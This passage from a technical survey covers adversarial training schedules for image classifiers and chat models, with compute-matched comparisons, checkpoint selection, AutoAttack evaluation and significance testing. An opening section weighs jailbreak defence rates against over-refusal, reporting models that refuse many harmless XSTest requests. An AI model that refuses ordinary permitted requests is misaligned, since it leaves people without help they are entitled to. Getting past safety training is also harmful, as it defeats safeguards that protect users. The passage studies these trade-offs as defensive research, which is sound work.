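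*MixAT* keeps the amount of harmless data constant in this comparison. *AlphaSteer* (2025) varies it, but shifts a model's internal activations towards refusal without adversarial training. It uses harmless requests to learn which activations to leave alone. Reducing the number of these requests from 14,000 to 3,000 lowered the share of XSTest questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 91.2% to 38.4%, while the average defence rate against seven attacks rose from 91.9% to 98.7%. The model with less harmless data would therefore look better in an evaluation that measured only attacks.

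Safety does not always require over-refusal, however. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation between these rates and compliance with harmful requests ($r=-0.032$). The model with the highest over-refusal rate still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. Frequent refusal is therefore poor evidence of robustness. However, the models differ in many ways, so the near-zero correlation does not rule out a trade-off within a single training method.

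*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) measures over-refusal on XSTest and on harmless requests worded like attacks. Its "clean" prompts are harmful requests without attack text, which the model already refuses. Training teaches the model to respond the same way when attack text is added. These clean prompts cannot replace harmless ones, because the correct response to all of them is a refusal.

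### Image results that apply to language models

The robustness of chat models also depends on the attack used in training. As with warped images, adding the missing type of attack to training helped more than any known reordering of the data.

Keeping some clean signal during a late adversarial phase also seems to help language models, though the evidence is less direct. RIFT and self-distillation both use a frozen model as a reference, much as Zhou and Pei used a clean teacher for image classifiers. The clean signal matters more for chat models, because without harmless examples nothing in the adversarial loss discourages the model from refusing every request.

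The problems with batch normalisation do not arise in BERT and most chat models, which normalise each token separately. Training on harmful and harmless requests can still require conflicting changes to the same parameters, and the over-refusal results suggest that it does.

Schedules that raise the perturbation limit gradually from zero depend on small, continuous changes. A developer can make such changes to a language model's embeddings and internal representations, so these schedules can be used there. For written attacks, the closest equivalent would be to allow more word changes over time, but changing even one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

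## Comparing schedules fairly

Published accuracies are a poor guide for choosing between adversarial-only, mixed-batch, delayed and alternating training because the runs differ in compute, tuning, stopping rule and test attack. A fair comparison on CIFAR-10 trains the same network with ten-step PGD at 8/255 under every schedule and controls for these differences.

### Matching the cost

One unit of compute is a forward and backward pass over every training image. A clean epoch takes 1 unit and an adversarial epoch takes 11, so 100 adversarial epochs take 1,100.

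| Schedule | Units per epoch, on average | Units for 100 epochs | Epochs for about 1,100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 11 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Mixed, both versions of every image | 12 | 1,200 | 92 |
| Mixed, half of each batch adversarial | 6 | 600 | 183 |
| Delayed, switch after 40% of the run | 7 | 700 | 157 |
| Alternating, one clean epoch per adversarial one | 6 | 600 | 183 |

Comparing schedules at equal epochs measures something different from comparing them at equal compute. If every schedule runs for 100 epochs, the comparison shows the effect of replacing adversarial images with clean ones or training on both. Alternation then has half as many adversarial epochs as purely adversarial training and uses much less compute, so a small loss of robustness doesn't make it a bad choice.

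Comparing schedules at equal compute shows which one to use when compute is fixed. Attacks take up nearly all of the compute, so all five runs train on about the same number of adversarial examples, between 91 and 100 per image, and differ mainly in how many clean images they add. But alternation also makes 83% more updates than adversarial-only training, and the extra updates alone could explain a gain. Both comparisons are worth running, along with a shorter baseline of 55 adversarial-only epochs, which takes 605 units of compute. If that baseline performs as well as 100 epochs of alternation, the clean epochs provided no benefit.

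Measured times won't match these counts exactly. An update needs gradients for the parameters, but an attack step needs only the gradient for the image. If a forward pass and each kind of gradient take equal time, an update takes three units of time and an attack step takes two. An adversarial epoch then takes about 7.7 times as long as a clean one (23/3). Loading and augmenting images adds the same time to both, which lowers the ratio further. In the delayed-training experiments of Gupta, Dube and Verma, the ratio was about 6.7.

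Hardware affects training time even more. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs in about an hour and a half on 32 processor cores designed for machine learning, while Gupta and colleagues needed 14.7 hours for 155 epochs of the same architecture. Training times are therefore comparable only between runs on the same hardware.

Validating with a 40-step attack on 1,024 images after every epoch also adds about 0.8 units of compute. This is minor next to an adversarial epoch but nearly doubles the compute for a clean one. Validating less often during clean phases avoids most of this overhead.

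### Settings that can imitate a better schedule

The learning rate needs the most care. The delayed run in the table switches at epoch 63. If the learning rate drops halfway and three quarters of the way through each run, the drops in this run come at epochs 79 and 118, so the network still has time to adapt at the high rate. The alternating run should last 182 epochs rather than 183, so that it starts with a clean epoch and ends with an adversarial one. Drops at epochs 92 and 136 give both kinds of data equal time at each rate. A second alternating run that ends on a clean epoch would show how much the type of the final epoch matters.

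Tuning can produce gains as large as those that papers report for new schedules. Rice and colleagues tried 13 combinations of starting learning rate, reduced learning rate and the epoch of the drop for plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18. The lowest robust test error in each run ranged from 46.0% to 51.0%, and the standard setting gave 46.7%. Someone who tuned only the new schedule could therefore gain 0.7 points from tuning alone. Every schedule, including the adversarial-only baseline, should get the same number of trial runs.

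The remaining settings are simpler to fix:

- All schedules should use the same augmentation, including mixup if any of them uses it.
- Weight averaging should apply to every schedule or to none. It raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points in Gowal and colleagues' experiments without any change of schedule.
- Re-estimated batch normalisation statistics should come from the same kind of data for every schedule.

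### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

The choice of checkpoint for each schedule can decide the result of a comparison. In Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 run, robust overfitting raised robust test error by 8.2 points while clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so robust overfitting can't be detected from clean accuracy. Robust error also rose from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the rise began before the first learning-rate drop.

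Lee and Chung (2026) later traced this decline to particular training images. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, they trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, with six methods and ten random seeds per method. At their peak robust accuracy, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack. For a WideResNet-28-10 the number was only 1,697, so the difficulty depends on the network as well as the image. In CIFAR-10 subsets built with up to 20% of such images, robust overfitting worsened as their share increased.

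Their explanation is that the network cannot find robust features for these images and eventually memorises noise in them instead. They prove this for a two-layer network that cannot represent one of two useful features. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports a compatible result in another simplified model, where increasing the number of hard training examples lowers robust accuracy. If the explanation holds for real networks, schedules with fewer late adversarial updates may overfit less because they train less on these images.

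Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, measured a gain that appears only at the last checkpoint. Every five epochs, they reset 3.5% of the parameters in the later layers to random values. This step alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at the last checkpoint from 44.44% with plain PGD training to 48.86%, a gain of 4.4 points, but both runs had 52.32% at the best checkpoint. Results should therefore include both the last checkpoint and one chosen by validation.

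Choosing the best epoch on the test set favours schedules whose accuracy fluctuates. Suppose two schedules both average 50% robust accuracy over their last 20 epochs, with independent, normally distributed fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 0.2 points for one and 1 point for the other. The highest of 20 values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best epoch would average 50.4% for the steadier schedule and 51.9% for the other. Alternation is especially likely to benefit because its accuracy can change with every block.

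Rice and colleagues found that robust error varied widely between epochs when they added 500,000 images labelled by another classifier. It averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, but was 40.2% at the best epoch. They attribute this gap mainly to the swings between epochs rather than to robust overfitting. Swings this large reflect real differences between checkpoints, and a developer may legitimately pick a good one, but only by using data other than the test set.

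Choosing a checkpoint with a validation set works almost as well as choosing it with the test set. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set. Every schedule should use the same selection rule, and clean and robust accuracy must come from the same checkpoint. Otherwise, an alternating run could take its clean accuracy from a clean epoch and its robust accuracy from an adversarial one.

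The validation attack must also be strong, or validation may favor the epoch with the most gradient masking. Gowal and colleagues use 40-step PGD and warn that early stopping needs strong attacks too. For training on several types of perturbation, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) recommends choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy under all of them together.

Schedules that use single-step attacks also need a check for catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a run in which validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Rice and colleagues note that running a stronger attack on the training images detects this failure, but not robust overfitting, which appears only on held-out images.

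### The final attacks

AutoAttack is the minimum for the final models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks and counted an image as correct only if the model withstood all of them:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit and halves it when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
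2. A targeted APGD takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, using a different loss.
3. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random trials per image and uses only the model's scores, not its gradients.

The different loss in the second attack matters because cross-entropy can hide a model's weaknesses. Suppose the logits are 8 for "frog", 5 for "cat" and 2 for "truck". Multiplying them all by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the probability of "frog" rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero, so the attack stands still. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio avoids this:

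$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The ratio is −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. The targeted attack uses a variant of this formula.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with AutoAttack and found lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. They call AutoAttack a minimal test rather than the ultimate attack. Models with random components need a version that averages gradients over repeated runs. The two APGD attacks alone can take 1,000 passes per image, or 200 units for the full test set, which is as much compute as 18 adversarial epochs. That is practical for a few final models but not after every epoch.

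A longer PGD attack is a useful second check, especially for mixed batches, whose robustness can collapse under many steps. Croce and Hein warn that the number of steps alone is a misleading measure of an attack's strength, because PGD with a fixed step size often stops improving early, so the check should use several step sizes and random starts. With 1,000 steps on 1,000 test images, each combination of step size and random start takes 20 units. If accuracy is still falling between 500 and 1,000 steps, the attack is too short.

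Networks with special layers need an attack designed for them. If a rule chooses between clean and adversarial normalisation layers, the attack should target the rule and the classifier together. If the network averages both paths, the gradient must pass through both. For example, *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) tested a model that combines images and text, and an attack designed around the method's own components reduced accuracy to 23.62%, compared with 27.48% under ordinary PGD. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) offers a more general check, a program that searches for effective combinations of attacks.

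The researcher should name the unseen attacks before training starts, to avoid selecting chance differences afterwards. In 12 independent tests of two equally good schedules, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level is 46%. For CIFAR-10, a reasonable list is changes of up to 16/255 per colour value, changes with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, spatial warping, recolouring and the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Each should have a fixed strength and be reported separately.

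### Is a gain of 1.2 points real?

For accuracy $p$ on $n$ test images, the standard error from the choice of images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.5 points, so a 95% interval extends about one point either way. A paper might report 51.2% robust accuracy for alternation and 50.0% for adversarial-only training. If the two models had separate test sets of this size, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx0.71$ points. The 1.2-point gain would be 1.7 standard errors, slightly less than the usual threshold of about two.

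Models are normally tested on the same images, which allows a more precise comparison. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the new model labels correctly, $c$ the number that only the old one does, and $n$ the size of the test set. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. For $n=10{,}000$, $b=560$ and $c=440$, the gain is 1.2 points and the standard error is 0.32 points. With $b=1{,}560$ and $c=1{,}440$, the gain is the same but the standard error is 0.55 points. Papers rarely print these counts, so researchers should save the predictions for every image.

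This calculation concerns two particular models, but a claim about schedules also has to allow for variation between training runs. Gowal and colleagues trained the same network ten times with the same settings and obtained 50.80 ± 0.23% robust accuracy and 84.85 ± 1.20% clean accuracy. If these spreads are standard deviations, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.33 points for robust accuracy and 1.70 for clean accuracy. Run-to-run variation would then be unlikely to produce a robust gain of 1.2 points, but could easily produce a clean gain of that size.

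With those spreads, three runs per schedule can detect a difference of about 0.5 points in robust accuracy at the 95% level. Detecting a 1.2-point difference in clean accuracy takes about ten runs per schedule. Other schedules may vary more than plain adversarial training, so each needs its own estimate of spread. A statistically significant gain can still come from treating the schedules unequally. Extra learning-rate tuning added 0.7 points in Rice and colleagues' experiments, and choosing the epoch with the best test result added 1.5 points to the unstable schedule's lead in the example above. Either could account for much of a 1.2-point gain, and more runs would not remove the bias.

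### Symptoms, likely causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy is high under ten-step PGD but much lower under AutoAttack | Gradient masking, often after mixed training with shared batch normalisation | Run longer attacks with several step sizes, and retrain with separate or no batch normalisation |
| Square Attack beats the attacks that use gradients | Gradient masking | Use the DLR loss and more random starts |
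| PGD accuracy falls to almost zero within an epoch, but the model resists the single-step training attack | Catastrophic overfitting | Test multi-step PGD on a training batch every epoch |
| Robust validation accuracy declines slowly while robust training accuracy rises | Robust overfitting | Compare the last checkpoint with the one chosen by validation |
| A schedule is better only at its last checkpoint | Less robust overfitting, with no higher peak | Stop the baseline early, using the same validation rule |
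| Clean and robust accuracy swing in opposite directions from block to block | Blocks too long for the learning rate, or running averages that follow the last block | Re-estimate the normalisation statistics, then try shorter blocks |
| Robust accuracy levels off at a low value after a delayed switch | Learning rate too low by the time of the switch | Switch earlier or raise the rate again |
| A schedule is better at equal cost but not at equal epochs | More updates, or a longer run | Vary the length of the baseline run |
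| A gain disappears with new random seeds | Variation between runs, or a lucky choice of checkpoint | Report the mean and spread of several runs |
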